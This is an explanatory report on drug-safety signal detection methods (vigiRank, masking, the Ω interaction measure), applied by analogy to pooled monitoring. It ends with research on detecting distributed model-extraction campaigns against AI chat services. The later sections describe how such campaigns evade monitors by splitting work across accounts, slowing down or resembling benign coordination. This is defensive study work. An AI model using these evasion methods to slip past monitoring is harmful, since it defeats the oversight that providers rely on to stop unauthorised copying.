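From February 2018 until 2025, companies that sold medicines containing certain substances also had to monitor EudraVigilance under a pilot scheme and notify regulators of any signal they considered valid. In almost eight years they sent 61 separate notifications. Regulators accepted 13 as valid and confirmed one, which the safety committee assessed in 2023. The industry said the scheme did little to improve patient safety, according to Citeline's *End In Sight For Onerous EU Signal Detection Pilot*.

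Regulators were already screening the same reports, which left the companies little to find, and the pilot covered only a limited list of substances. The low yield therefore does not show that the companies judged poorly. EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) explains that, under the new rules, every company must monitor the database but can decide at which stage to use it. Instead of sending separate notifications, companies now apply to change the product information or discuss the signal in their regular safety reports.

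### Ranking by the quality of reports

Disproportionality treats a detailed report from a hospital and a one-line message as equal. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which analyses VigiBase for the World Health Organization, developed a method called vigiRank that also considers the reports themselves. It scores each pair on five features:

- whether people report it disproportionately
- how many of its reports are nearly complete
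- how many arrived in the last three years
- how many include a written account of what happened
- how many countries report it more often than expected

The weights come from a logistic regression, a model that adds up evidence on the scale of log odds. This resembles adding logarithms of likelihood ratios, except that the model fits all the weights together and can allow for overlap between features. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) gives an invented example of a pair with eight reports. Three are nearly complete, three are recent, three include written accounts, and four countries report the pair more often than expected. The pair scores 0.19, while a pair with disproportionality and none of the other features scores 0.023, a tenfold difference in odds.

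The centre began to use vigiRank routinely in May 2014, so Caster and colleagues could test it on signals that nobody yet knew about. They considered only serious reactions to drugs that had first appeared in the database within the past five years. Each drug-reaction pair had at most 30 reports, which came from at least two countries. Staff worked down the list from the highest score for about two weeks and sent the most convincing pairs to experts for detailed assessment. A pair counted as a signal if the centre decided to warn national agencies about it.

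The comparison came from the centre's records for 2009 to 2013. In those years, staff assessed similar pairs when the lower limit of the IC first rose above zero.

| | vigiRank, 2014 | Disproportionality alone, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| First assessments | 194 | 1,592 |
| Sent to detailed assessment | 18 (9%) | 215 (14%) |
| Signals | 6 (3.1%) | 19 (1.2%) |
| First assessments per signal | 32 | 84 |

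Reviewers using vigiRank needed less than half as many first assessments to find each signal, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. But with only six signals, the true yield could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. The staff and the assessment process had also changed between the two periods. Caster and colleagues argue that these changes mainly affected which pairs went on to detailed assessment, rather than the experts' final decisions.

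Part of the gain may come from how staff used the scores. With vigiRank they read only the top of a ranked list, while with the IC they assessed every pair that crossed a threshold. Ranking pairs by disproportionality might have narrowed the gap. The test also measured yield rather than sensitivity, so it is unknown how many real signals lay further down the list. Caster and colleagues worked at the centre that developed the method, and they called for independent verification.

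As in drug safety, the quality of the underlying records can help rank combinations in pooled monitoring. A combination supported by detailed, recent records from several independent sources deserves attention before one based on old or incomplete entries. But the centre could learn its weights from past safety signals, and few organisations have a comparable collection of confirmed dangerous plans.

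### Masking

Many reports about one medicine can hide a problem with another, an effect drug-safety analysts call masking. Suppose users of a different drug, which is known to cause reaction Y, send 5,000 new reports of that reaction to the invented database. The reaction now appears in 6,000 of 1,005,000 reports, so the expected count for drug X rises from 2 to about 12. Drug X still has 10 reports of the reaction, but that is now slightly fewer than expected by chance, so the alert disappears even though nothing about drug X has changed.

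EMA reduces the problem by calculating separately for five regions. If all 5,000 reports come from North America, the expected count in Europe stays the same and drug X can still raise an alert there. Analysts can also divide reports by patient age or time period. According to EMA's guideline, such subgroups improved both sensitivity and precision in large international databases, but small databases may have too few reports in each group. An EMA working group has assessed how much reports related to COVID-19 masked other pairs.

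A pooled monitor that compares observed and expected counts has the same weakness. For example, a sales campaign that leads thousands of customers to open accounts and transfer money would raise the expected count for that combination and could hide a small group doing the same for a harmful reason.

### Reporting bias

People report some harms more readily than others. News coverage, legal claims, patient support programmes and published case series can increase reports without any change in the medicine's safety. The ratio of observed to expected reports corrects for some of this. If publicity doubles all reports for drug X, the observed and expected counts both double and the ratio stays the same. But if it doubles only the reports of reaction Y with drug X, the expected count barely changes and the ratio almost doubles.

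Statistics alone cannot separate the effects of such publicity from real harm, so reviewers read the individual reports. They look for a plausible delay between taking the medicine and falling ill, and for other possible causes of the illness. EMA leaves reports from legal claims out of its routine calculations and removes duplicates, which arise when a doctor and a manufacturer report the same incident. In 2025 it assessed 202,820 possible pairs of duplicates and combined many of them into 106,666 master reports.

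More reports can also produce more alerts, even if the extra reports contain no useful information. Since November 2017, companies and national authorities have had to report non-serious reactions within the European Economic Area to EMA. Candore and colleagues found that including non-serious reports increased alerts by 5.5%. They repeated the analysis with artificial reports that named the same drugs and reactions equally often but paired them at random. Alerts rose by 4.4%, so volume alone could explain most of the increase.

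The real reports still helped a little, raising sensitivity from 10.8% to 11.2% without reducing precision. The random ones raised sensitivity only to 10.9% and slightly reduced precision. An organisation that adds a new source of records to a pooled monitor can run the same test. If shuffled records produce almost as many new alerts as the real ones, the new source is mostly adding noise.

### The missing denominator

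Agencies cannot tell from spontaneous reports how often a medicine causes harm, because nobody knows exactly how many people took it or how many had a reaction without reporting it. Disproportionality analysis instead compares reports about one medicine with reports about others. An agency can use this comparison to notice an unusual pair, but not to calculate a patient's risk or decide which of two medicines is safer.

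When an agency has data from another source on how widely a product is used, it can compare the number of reports with the number of cases that would have happened anyway. Suppose a million people receive a vaccine, and a certain illness normally affects 2 in 100,000 people a year. In the 42 days after vaccination, about 2.3 of them would fall ill by coincidence (1,000,000 × 2/100,000 × 42/365). Ten reports would then be a strong reason to investigate. Two reports would be close to the expected number but could still indicate a problem, because if people report only a quarter of cases, two reports correspond to about eight illnesses.

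EMA's working group has studied how to produce such observed-to-expected analyses quickly, and national authorities want to use health records more when they assess signals. The safety committee can also ask a company to run a study that follows people who take the medicine, according to EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026). These methods take more time and data, so agencies use them on the few pairs that have already passed a less demanding screen.

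The organisation in the running example does have a denominator, because its records cover all million cases each week, but it lacks reports of harm. Doctors and patients tell a drug-safety agency when something has gone wrong, whereas a dangerous plan may produce no visible harm until it succeeds.

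## Finding harmful combinations of drugs

Two medicines can together cause a harm that neither often causes alone. For example, one may block the enzyme that breaks down the other, so that the patient in effect takes an overdose. To find such pairs, analysts have to count how often two drugs and a reaction occur together, which makes the task more like finding dangerous combinations of activity.

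Methods for finding harmful drug combinations are less mature than those for single drugs. *Improving Detection of Arrhythmia Drug-Drug Interactions in Pharmacovigilance Data* (Vilar, Lorberbaum and colleagues, 2015) called the false positive rates of existing methods prohibitively high. In *A Feasibility Study of Drug–Drug Interaction Signal Detection in Regular Pharmacovigilance* (2020), Hult, Sartori and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other organisation that routinely used statistics to screen reports for interactions. In *Exploring the impact of design criteria for reference sets on performance evaluation* (2023), Kontsioti, Maskell and Pirmohamed wrote that, as far as they understood, two methods were in routine use.

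### Adding or multiplying risks

Drugs interact when the risk of taking them together exceeds what their separate risks predict, so the analyst must choose how to calculate the predicted risk. Thakrar, Borel Grundschober and Doessegger (2007), in *Detecting signals of drug–drug interactions in a spontaneous reports database*, compared two ways of doing this, using reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. One of their examples was torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm, in people taking both the stomach drug cisapride and the antibiotic erythromycin.

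| Drugs taken | Torsades per 1,000 reported events |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.24 |
| Erythromycin alone | 2.7 |
| Cisapride alone | 6.2 |
| Both, if the risks add | 8.7 |
| Both, if the risks multiply | 70 |
| Both, observed | 22 |

Cisapride alone raises the background rate by about 6 and erythromycin alone by about 2.5, so adding their effects predicts a rate of 8.7 for the pair. Expressed as ratios, the same increases are about 26 times and 11 times the background rate, so multiplying the effects predicts 70. (Thakrar and colleagues give 84 because they rounded the background rate to 0.2.) The observed rate is two and a half times what adding predicts, but less than a third of what multiplying predicts. The two drugs are known to interact, so a test based on multiplying misses a real danger here.

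Thakrar and colleagues tried both tests on four known interactions and four pairs with no known interaction. The additive test classified all eight correctly. The multiplicative test found one of the four interactions at the usual 5% level and another at the 10% level. But eight hand-picked examples provide little evidence about error rates. A test with a false positive rate of about 50% could still classify all four pairs with no known interaction correctly.

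*A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance* (Norén, Sundberg and colleagues, 2007) also gives a public health argument for adding the risks of two drugs, taken from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. If the risks add, the same number of people come to harm whether one group takes both drugs or two separate groups take one each. Doctors could prevent any cases beyond that number by not prescribing the drugs together.

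Norén and colleagues give the example of two cholesterol drugs, cerivastatin and gemfibrozil. Rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle, appears in 0.1% of reports that name neither drug, 4% of those that name only gemfibrozil, 25% of those that name only cerivastatin and 76% of those that name both. Adding the drugs' separate effects predicts about 27% for reports that name both. A standard logistic regression, which multiplies odds, predicts about 94%, so it makes a pair known to be dangerous look safer than expected.

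Multiplying is still useful as a stricter test. If each drug raises the risk by itself, a pair that exceeds the multiplicative prediction also exceeds the additive one, so exceeding the multiplicative prediction is stronger evidence of an interaction.

Pooled monitoring usually needs the multiplicative prediction, because the likelihood ratios of independent signs multiply. In the earlier example of two monitors, one flag raised the probability of danger from one in a million to about 20 in a million, and two flags raised it to about 400 in a million. Adding the two increases would give only 39 in a million, so almost every pair of useful, independent signs would count as an interaction. A monitor that adds the logarithms of likelihood ratios is already multiplying the ratios, so it underestimates only the combinations that are more dangerous than multiplication predicts.

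### The Ω measure

Norén and colleagues proposed a measure, Ω (omega), that compares the number of reports naming both drugs and the reaction with the number expected if the drugs' risks add. Let f₀₀ be the share of reports naming neither drug in which the reaction is named. Let f₁₀ and f₀₁ be the corresponding shares for reports that name only drug A and only drug B, respectively. The calculation has four steps.

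1. Convert each share to odds, o = f / (1 − f). The odds compare reports of this reaction with reports of all others. If the drugs barely change the others, the odds are proportional to the risk, and analysts can add them as they would add risks.
2. Add the odds for the two drugs and subtract the background odds, which would otherwise count twice. If a drug appears to lower the risk, use the background odds for it instead.
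3. Convert the total back to a share, g₁₁, and multiply it by the number of reports that name both drugs, n₁₁. The result is the expected count, E.
4. Add half a report to the observed count, n₁₁₁, and to the expected count, then take the base-2 logarithm of their ratio.

In symbols:

g₁₁ = 1 − 1 / (max(o₀₀, o₁₀) + max(o₀₀, o₀₁) − o₀₀ + 1)

E = g₁₁ × n₁₁

Ω = log₂((n₁₁₁ + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

Suppose a reaction appears in 1% of reports that name neither drug, 3% of those that name only drug A, 4% of those that name only drug B, and 25 of the 200 that name both. The odds for the first three groups are 0.0101, 0.0309 and 0.0417, so the expected odds for both drugs together are 0.0309 + 0.0417 − 0.0101 = 0.0625. This corresponds to 5.9% of reports, or 11.8 of the 200. Ω is log₂(25.5 / 12.3) = 1.06, which means the reaction was reported slightly more than twice as often as expected.

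The half reports provide the same shrinkage as in the IC. Analysts raise an alert if the lower end of the 95% interval is above 0. A quick approximation is:

Ω₀₂₅ = Ω − 1.96 / (ln 2 × √n₁₁₁)

In the example this gives 1.06 − 0.57 = 0.49, so the pair raises an alert. If the analyst had multiplied the risks instead, the expected share would have been 3% × 4% / 1% = 12%, or 24 reports, so the 25 reports would not have stood out.

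The approximation produces alerts too easily when counts are tiny. If the expected count is almost zero, two reports are enough for an alert, but an exact calculation with the gamma distribution requires three.

Norén and colleagues screened the World Health Organization's database as it stood at the end of 2004 and obtained 14,927 alerts. Many of the highest scores came from problems in the data. Ten of the top 20 alerts came from a series of 25 reports of squint that the software's duplicate check narrowly missed. Three others involved cerivastatin and gemfibrozil, and the researchers traced them to about 600 very similar reports that a law firm had sent to a drug company. Another alert linked the painkiller celecoxib and the antidepressant citalopram to drug abuse. Those patients had received one drug in place of the other because the brand names Celebrex and Celexa are so alike, so the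 alert was worth discovering but was not evidence of an interaction.

### Tests on simulated and real reports

Gosho, Maruo and colleagues (2017), in *Utilization of chi-square statistics for screening adverse drug-drug interactions*, proposed a rival to Ω for rare reactions. It uses the same expected count but no shrinkage:

χ = (n₁₁₁ − E − 0.5) / √E

A value above 2 raises an alert, and the worked example scores 3.7. In simulations with at most two reports of the reaction, the new method had a sensitivity of 9% to 29% and a false positive rate of 1% to 8%. For Ω, the ranges were 3% to 24% and 1% to 6%. Some of the new method's extra sensitivity may therefore come from a looser threshold, although it also had a larger area under its ROC curve.

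In *A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods*, Jung and Jung (2024) tested six methods on a wider range of counts. Each simulated database had 10,000 reports naming both drugs, and they repeated each setting 3,000 times. The table shows how often two of the methods detected interactions whose true rates were 1.6 to 5 times the rate expected if the two drugs' effects were added.

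| Average reports of the reaction with both drugs | Sensitivity of Ω | Sensitivity of the chi-square method |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1.8 | 7% to 10% | 12% to 21% |
| 6 to 9 | 29% to 58% | 28% to 58% |
| 51 to 81 | 99% to 100% | 98% to 100% |

Both methods probably perform worse than the top row suggests, because Jung and Jung added one report to every simulated pair to avoid counts of zero. A pair that should have averaged half a report therefore averaged one and a half.

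When the risks merely added, Ω had a false positive rate of up to 5.5%. Hult and colleagues found 7.4 million combinations of two drugs and a reaction in VigiBase, so even a 5% rate across all of them would produce 370,000 false alerts.

When the drugs' risks multiplied, Ω raised alerts for up to 19% of pairs. Jung and Jung count these as false positives, but by the additive definition they are real interactions. Sensitivity also depends on which definition a test is designed to use. In one setting, the reaction rates were 0.1% with neither drug, 0.2% and 0.4% with one, and 0.8% with both. Adding the drugs' excess risks predicts a rate of 0.5% with both, so Ω raised an alert every time. Multiplying their relative risks predicts exactly 0.8%, so the multiplicative test raised an alert only 2.7% of the time.

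Precautions against a known danger can hide it in real data. Jung and Jung also examined 1.1 million Korean reports, including some about potassium chloride and spironolactone, which together can raise blood potassium to dangerous levels. High blood potassium appeared in 10.5% of reports that named only spironolactone but in 5.4% of those that named both drugs, so none of the standard comparisons with the single drugs indicated extra harm. Jung and Jung suggest that methods may miss known interactions because doctors rarely prescribe the drugs together.

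Measured performance also depends on the reference set, the list of true and false interactions used as an answer key. Kontsioti and colleagues used a large set of 4,455 true interactions and 4,544 negative examples, along with 9.2 million US reports. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random true interaction scores higher than a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

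On examples that could be tested both ways, Ω scored 0.60 when each medical term counted separately and 0.54 when related terms counted as one event. An additive regression model scored 0.46 with separate terms, slightly worse than chance. A similar model had correctly classified all eight of Thakrar and colleagues' examples.

When Kontsioti and colleagues kept only examples from a list of inherently serious events that medicines often cause, the area under the curve rose by 0.07 to 0.10 across the three methods they tested. It fell by 0.02 to 0.04 when they kept only common events. A developer could therefore make a method look better by choosing easier examples, without improving it.

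A poor answer key can produce even more misleading results. In *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems*, Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi (2019) report that their own method had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 93%. But they built the answer key with another statistical formula, so these figures measure how well the two formulas agree, not how many real interactions the method finds.

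### A search of 13.6 million reports

Hult and colleagues at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre carried out the search in September 2016, using 13.6 million reports in VigiBase. They ranked combinations with a logistic regression that combined Ω with other evidence.

| Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lower bound of Ω is above 0 | 0.6 |
| Both drugs involve the same liver enzyme in a way that could cause an interaction | 0.4 |
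| Reporter marked both drugs as interacting | 0.6 per report |
| Written account contains "interact" | 0.4 per report |
| Report uses a standard term for an interaction | 0.3 per report |
| Patient took only these two drugs, at the same time, and recovered after stopping one or both | 0.4 per report |
| Treatment had an unexpected effect | 0.2 per report |
| Treatment was stronger or weaker than usual, with supporting detail such as the doses | 0.2 or 0.3 per report |

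The weights add on the log-odds scale. A statistical excess of any size multiplies the odds of an interaction by only 1.8, whereas five reports that mark both drugs as interacting multiply the odds by 20. The ranking therefore depends heavily on what reporters suspected.

Filters then removed combinations that were reported in only one country, had no recent reports or did not involve a serious event, along with interactions that software could find in reference works. Of the 50,000 highest-ranked combinations, 14% remained. Twenty-one specialists began reviewing these, but after two days and 129 combinations they had found nothing that deserved a detailed assessment. Hult and colleagues therefore added a filter to favour combinations with at least three written accounts, and the specialists continued for the rest of the eight-day review.

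| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Combinations of two drugs and a reaction | 7.4 million |
| Combinations with 2 to 30 reports | 1.6 million |
| Combinations reviewed | 691 |
| Drug pairs in those combinations | 407 |
| – already known to interact | 157 |
| – closed for other reasons | 232 |
| – kept under review | 8 |
| – assessed in depth | 10 |
| Pairs that became safety signals | 3 |

One signal linked the combination of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and the blood-pressure drug enalapril to kidney injury. Another linked the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin and the anti-clotting drug ticagrelor to muscle breakdown. The last linked the psychiatric drugs quetiapine and valproic acid to several problems, including coma.

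Known interactions made up 39% of the reviewed pairs, even though the filters had already removed many. Hult and colleagues suggest that reporters are more likely to mention an interaction when they have heard of it, and the model gives such reports more weight. Most other pairs failed because the evidence was thin or because each drug could cause the reaction by itself. Six of the ten pairs assessed in depth failed, usually because no individual report was convincing or because the patients were taking several other drugs.

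Timing can help show whether one drug or the combination caused the harm. Rosuvastatin can damage muscle by itself, but three patients had taken it for months or years without trouble and developed muscle damage only after they added ticagrelor. This sequence, which a count of reports leaves out, suggests that the combination was responsible.

About one reviewed pair in 136 became a signal, a yield of 0.7%. The centre's earlier searches for problems with single drugs had yielded 1.2% with disproportionality and 3.1% with vigiRank. With only three signals, the true yield of the interaction search could be from about 0.2% to 2%, so it may not be worse than the older single-drug search with disproportionality. Hult and colleagues did not measure how many interactions the search missed, so its sensitivity is unknown.

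Another option is to start with a shorter list of combinations. In *Study uses AI to cast light on harmful drug-drug interactions* (2024), Vanderbilt University Medical Center describes how its researchers used software to search 160,321 scientific articles and found 111 interactions linked to severe reactions. They then checked these against the medical records of more than 3.4 million patients. With 111 candidates, a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below about 1 in 2,200 for each, compared with about 1 in 150 million for all 7.4 million combinations in VigiBase. Checking against separate records also prevents a chance pattern in one source from being used to confirm itself. But a search of the literature can find only interactions that somebody has already written about.

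Few of the problems that reach Europe's drug safety committee are interactions between medicines. Of the 60 signals in EMA's list for 2025, only one clearly describes one medicine changing the effect of another. It concerns tirzepatide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug that may weaken the effect of warfarin and similar blood thinners. The assessment was still under way at the end of the year. A second entry also involves two medicines, but it describes the cancer drug enzalutamide interfering with a laboratory test, which makes levels of the heart drug digoxin look higher than they are.

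By contrast, Norén and colleagues cite estimates that interactions cause between 6% and 30% of adverse reactions. The two figures measure different things, because doctors already know about many of the interactions that harm patients, and a known interaction does not produce a new signal. The low count could mean that few interactions remain to be found, or that the present system is poor at finding them.

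### Which lessons apply to dangerous plans

**People file drug reports after a harm occurs.** Ω depends on this because it compares how often the reaction appears with both drugs together and with each alone. The organisation in the running example has no such reports, so it could use Ω for a common harm that it can confirm later, such as payment fraud, but not for an attack that has never happened.

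People's suspicions can help detect harmful combinations in both settings. Strandell, Norén and Hägg note in *Key Elements in Adverse Drug Interaction Safety Signals* (2013) that careful observers in clinics are often the first to detect harmful interactions. All three signals that Hult and colleagues found came partly from reporters who suspected an interaction. An organisation can let staff record that two events seemed connected, and give those notes weight in its scores. Many of the notes will probably describe patterns it already knows.

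The same pair of drugs can harm patients in many countries, and the simulations show how much Ω depends on that repetition. Like the frequency tests described earlier, Ω would miss a plan carried out only once, but it could find a scheme that many fraudsters copy.

The parts of Hult and colleagues' model that do not depend on counts are more useful for detecting a unique plan. Knowledge of liver enzymes can make an interaction plausible before anyone has reported it. Similarly, an expert can ask whether two activities fit together as steps toward a particular harm. The quality of the records also matters, as it does in vigiRank. Hult and colleagues thought that the detailed databases of companies and national regulators would be better for finding interactions than the public US database, which has less information on each report.

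**Plans can involve more than two parts.** Noguchi and colleagues note that some interaction methods cannot handle three or more drugs, and that at least one method that can requires very rapidly increasing amounts of calculation as drugs are added. To show that four activities are more dangerous together than any smaller set predicts, an analyst may also need harm rates for all 15 other combinations of their presence and absence, and many of those combinations would have almost no data.

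Larger combinations also produce overlapping alerts. Quetiapine and valproic acid made up 50 of the 691 combinations that the specialists reviewed, because each reaction with the pair counted as a separate combination. Hult and colleagues suggest screening each pair of drugs across all its reactions instead, which would merge such alerts, much as pooled monitoring merges alerts by scoring whole actors.

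**Plans may be unfinished.** Drug-safety reviewers who are unsure can wait for more reports, as they did with eight of the 407 pairs. A monitor has to judge a plan before its most revealing steps, because waiting may allow the harm to happen. The order of events still helps. In the supplier fraud described at the start, an employee who has approved invoices for years gives no reason for concern, but an approval soon after the same employee created the supplier and changed its bank details is much more suspicious.

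**People who plan harm may hide it.** EMA can publish its alert rules because a medicine's effects don't change in response to them. An attacker, however, can replace a step, slow down or divide the work among several accounts to try to avoid an alert. Incomplete drug reports show how dividing the work can weaken detection. Norén and colleagues explain that if a report omits one of two interacting drugs, the reaction counts against the other drug alone. This lowers the observed count for the pair and raises the expected count.

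In the worked example, suppose 1,000 reports name only drug A. If 10 of the 25 reports of the reaction with both drugs had omitted drug B, the observed count would fall to 15 and the expected count would rise from 11.8 to 12.9. Ω would drop from 1.06 to 0.21, and the alert would disappear. An attacker who performs one step under a second account has the same effect on a pooled monitor that does not link the accounts.

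## Harmless coordination that resembles a plan

A monitor can look for a plan divided among several accounts by searching for accounts that behave alike, even if nothing else links them. This search can also pick up benign coordination, which is harmless activity that resembles a joint plan. For example, students with the same deadline ask about the same problems, a firm's scripts send near-identical requests from several accounts, and a team testing a product may run the same questions every night.

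### Coincidence and real coordination

Some harmless groups look coordinated by chance, while others really do act together for an innocent reason. More data clears the first kind but makes the second look more suspicious. Suppose a group of accounts normally sends 10 requests a week about some topic, and this week it sends 15. Such counts vary by roughly the square root of their average, so 15 is only about 1.6 standard deviations above normal and could easily be chance. If it was chance, the next nine weeks will average about 10 requests, and the ten-week total will be about 105, which is unremarkable. If the accounts belong to students whose course covers the topic, and they keep sending 15 requests a week, the total will be about 150, five standard deviations above normal.

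Corrections for multiple testing, such as Bonferroni's, do not solve this problem either, because they only guard against chance findings, and the students' coordination is real. The mistake is to infer that they are planning harm.

Researchers who study social media have tried to separate harmless coordination from harmful coordination. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) points out that activists coordinate without deceiving anyone, and that one person acting alone can deceive others with a single fake account. At that time, nobody had reported a successful automatic method for telling genuine coordination from deceptive coordination. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) still described only limited success, including at telling harmless coordination from harmful.

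*On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020) tested one such method on ten Twitter disinformation campaigns and four harmless communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academics and randomly chosen users. The software recorded which accounts did the same thing, such as posting the same link within a minute of each other. When its training data included the same campaigns and communities, precision and sensitivity were about 98%. On new ones, precision fell to 60% and sensitivity to 88%. When harmless communities outnumbered campaigns by about nine to one instead of three to one, precision on new groups was 28%.

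Vargas and colleagues then examined the ten days on which the software most often mistook harmless activity for a campaign. On three of those days, politicians were reacting to public events. Members of Congress were responding to the State of the Union address and a declaration of national emergency, and members of Parliament were marking Remembrance Sunday. The researchers found no event to explain the other seven days.

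### The benign-coordination barrier

Khilar's *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies the problem for distillation, training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models, but some developers copy a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such copying is illicit because it lacks permission, but the individual requests can be ordinary questions, and their text does not show whether permission was given.

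A monitor that searches for unusually coordinated groups will find one every week, because some harmless group is always the most coordinated. A campaign is visible only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive harmless group of the same period. Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier. If the monitor may raise a false alarm in 1% of weeks, the barrier is the score that the most distinctive harmless group exceeds in only 1% of weeks. An organisation can measure it from harmless traffic, without having seen an attack.

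Suppose the highest-scoring harmless group is usually a university class with a score of 6, but in one week out of 20 a software firm runs tests that score 9. To keep false alarms to 1% of weeks, the organisation has to set its threshold above 9. A campaign that scores 8 will go undetected every week, even though it is the highest-scoring group in 19 weeks out of 20.

In a simulation with 100 accounts, Khilar tested detectors that measured how concentrated the requests were. They caught every attack when there was little harmless coordination, but none once each period contained one tight cluster of ten harmless accounts, because those clusters scored 83 to 159 for concentration and the attacks only 26 to 30.

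In theory, the threshold for flagging a campaign should also rise with the number of harmless groups. If ten groups a week have independent scores, the threshold has to be higher than the scores of about 99.9% of such groups to keep the chance of a false alarm in any week at 1%. In Khilar's real chat data, however, the threshold for one of the main scores stayed flat as the population grew.

### The limit set by an exact look-alike

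Suppose a harmless group whose records are indistinguishable from the campaign's appears in a share π of harmless weeks, and the rest of the traffic does not depend on whether it appears. A test may raise an alarm in at most a share α of harmless weeks. Some of those alarms occur in weeks with the look-alike, so:

α ≥ π × P(alarm when the look-alike is present)

Dividing by π shows that the test can raise an alarm in at most α/π of the weeks that contain the look-alike. A week with the campaign produces the same kind of records, so the same limit applies:

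detection rate ≤ α / π

Suppose the test may raise false alarms in at most 1% of harmless weeks (α), and 20% of harmless weeks contain the look-alike (π). The test can then detect at most 5% of campaigns. Out of 1,000 harmless weeks, 200 contain the look-alike, and the test may raise ten false alarms. Even if all ten fall in those 200 weeks, the test flags the look-alike only 5% of the time, and it cannot flag the campaign any more often. To catch 90% of campaigns, the organisation would have to accept false alarms in at least 18% of harmless weeks.

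This limit applies to every method that uses the same records, including a language model that reads a group's requests together, as in Brown and colleagues' system. Only new information can remove the limit. It has no effect when look-alikes appear in at most a share α of weeks, because α/π is then at least 100%.

The same reasoning applies to single cases. Suppose 1,000 harmless cases in the running example have the same records as the week's dangerous one. The reviewers can examine only 200 of these 1,001 cases, and no score can distinguish the dangerous one from the rest, so they have about a 20% chance of opening it. If they do open it, they will still need information from outside the records to recognise it.

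### How long a small difference takes to detect

Most harmless groups will differ at least slightly from a campaign, and a lasting difference adds up. Let D be the average amount by which one week of campaign traffic raises the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Statisticians call D the relative entropy. A monitor can multiply the likelihood ratios of successive weeks and raise an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. In harmless traffic the product has an average of 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. In campaign traffic its logarithm grows by D a week on average, so the expected wait is:

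weeks to detect ≈ ln(1/α) / D

For an α of 1%, this is 4.6 / D. If weekly scores follow a bell curve and a campaign raises their average by d standard deviations, D equals d²/2. The table is for a campaign that sends 1,640 requests a week, as in Khilar's main experiment.

| Rise in average weekly score | D | Weeks to detect | Requests sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 9 | 15,000 |
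| 0.5 | 0.125 | 37 | 60,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 147 | 242,000 |

Halving the difference quadruples the wait. Reducing the false alarm rate, α, from 1% to one in a million only triples it, because the wait depends on the logarithm of α.

Much of the harm may happen before the alarm. Khilar trained a small model on the questions and answers that a campaign would have collected, and 10,000 of them raised its accuracy on school maths problems by about 16 percentage points. Every campaign in the table would have sent that many requests before the monitor detected it. However, a campaign that looks more like ordinary use may gain less from each request. The campaigns that escaped every detector achieved at most 42% of the improvement of an easily detected one, although this result comes from one small model and one maths test.

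Some plans end before this method can detect them. Detecting a plan within three weeks at an α of 1% requires a D of about 1.5, or a rise of about 1.75 standard deviations in the weekly score. The practical version that Khilar tested took about three weeks to detect even obvious campaigns, because it limits how much evidence one week can add.

D must also measure the difference between the campaign and the harmless activity most similar to it. If a firm's weekly tests produce records identical to a campaign's, D is zero and waiting does not help tell them apart. If the monitor instead compares both with average traffic, evidence will build up against the firm just as it does against the campaign.

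### An experiment with real chat logs

Khilar used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treated each coded internet address as an account. The development data contained about a million messages from 98,331 addresses, and Khilar used its last 24 weeks to test and improve the detectors. The final test used 17 later weeks that had not been used in the design. In both periods, Khilar planted 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 requests a week. Each sent about as many as an ordinary account, so none stood out by volume.

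The software summarised the topics of each account's requests and compared them with traffic from the previous four weeks. It then looked for a group of accounts that differed from normal in a similar way, and compared the group's score with scores from past weeks. The two-scale test gave more weight to accounts that differed more from normal. Hollowed selection used only the direction of each account's difference from normal. Multi-outlier selection did this for up to 20 groups and used the highest score.

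The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm in the 17 untouched weeks. The plain campaigns sent questions from a collection of maths problems, while the harmless testers sent questions from a maths benchmark, a standard set of problems for measuring how good a model is.

| Planted activity | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain campaign from 50 accounts | 86% | 100% | 97% |
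| Benchmark run from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Benchmark run from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |
| Random real requests from 50 accounts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Monitors that judged one account at a time caught almost none of the plain campaigns in the development weeks, so pooling made a large difference. But the pooled detectors flagged a harmless benchmark run from ten accounts as often as they flagged a campaign. Benchmark runs also triggered the two-scale test about 80% of the time in the development weeks. A broader benchmark covering many subjects triggered it only 2% to 7% of the time, because the test responds to groups that concentrate on a topic unusual in ordinary traffic and cannot recognise copying itself.

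The false alarm rate of about 2% therefore depends on how many such groups ordinary traffic contains. If benchmark runs from ten accounts took place in 20% of weeks, they alone would make the two-scale test raise false alarms in about 17% of weeks.

The level of harmless coordination also changed over time. Thresholds that Khilar set once, using early weeks, produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%. Thresholds based on a moving window of whole past weeks worked better. Shuffling requests or accounts between weeks did not, because it destroyed the harmless coordination that the threshold had to allow for. A shuffled comparison, like the one EMA's staff used for non-serious reports, can show how many alerts arise by chance but not how many come from real, innocent groups. By one measure, accounts were 1.14 times as coordinated as in shuffled data during the development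 weeks and 2.22 times as coordinated during the untouched weeks.

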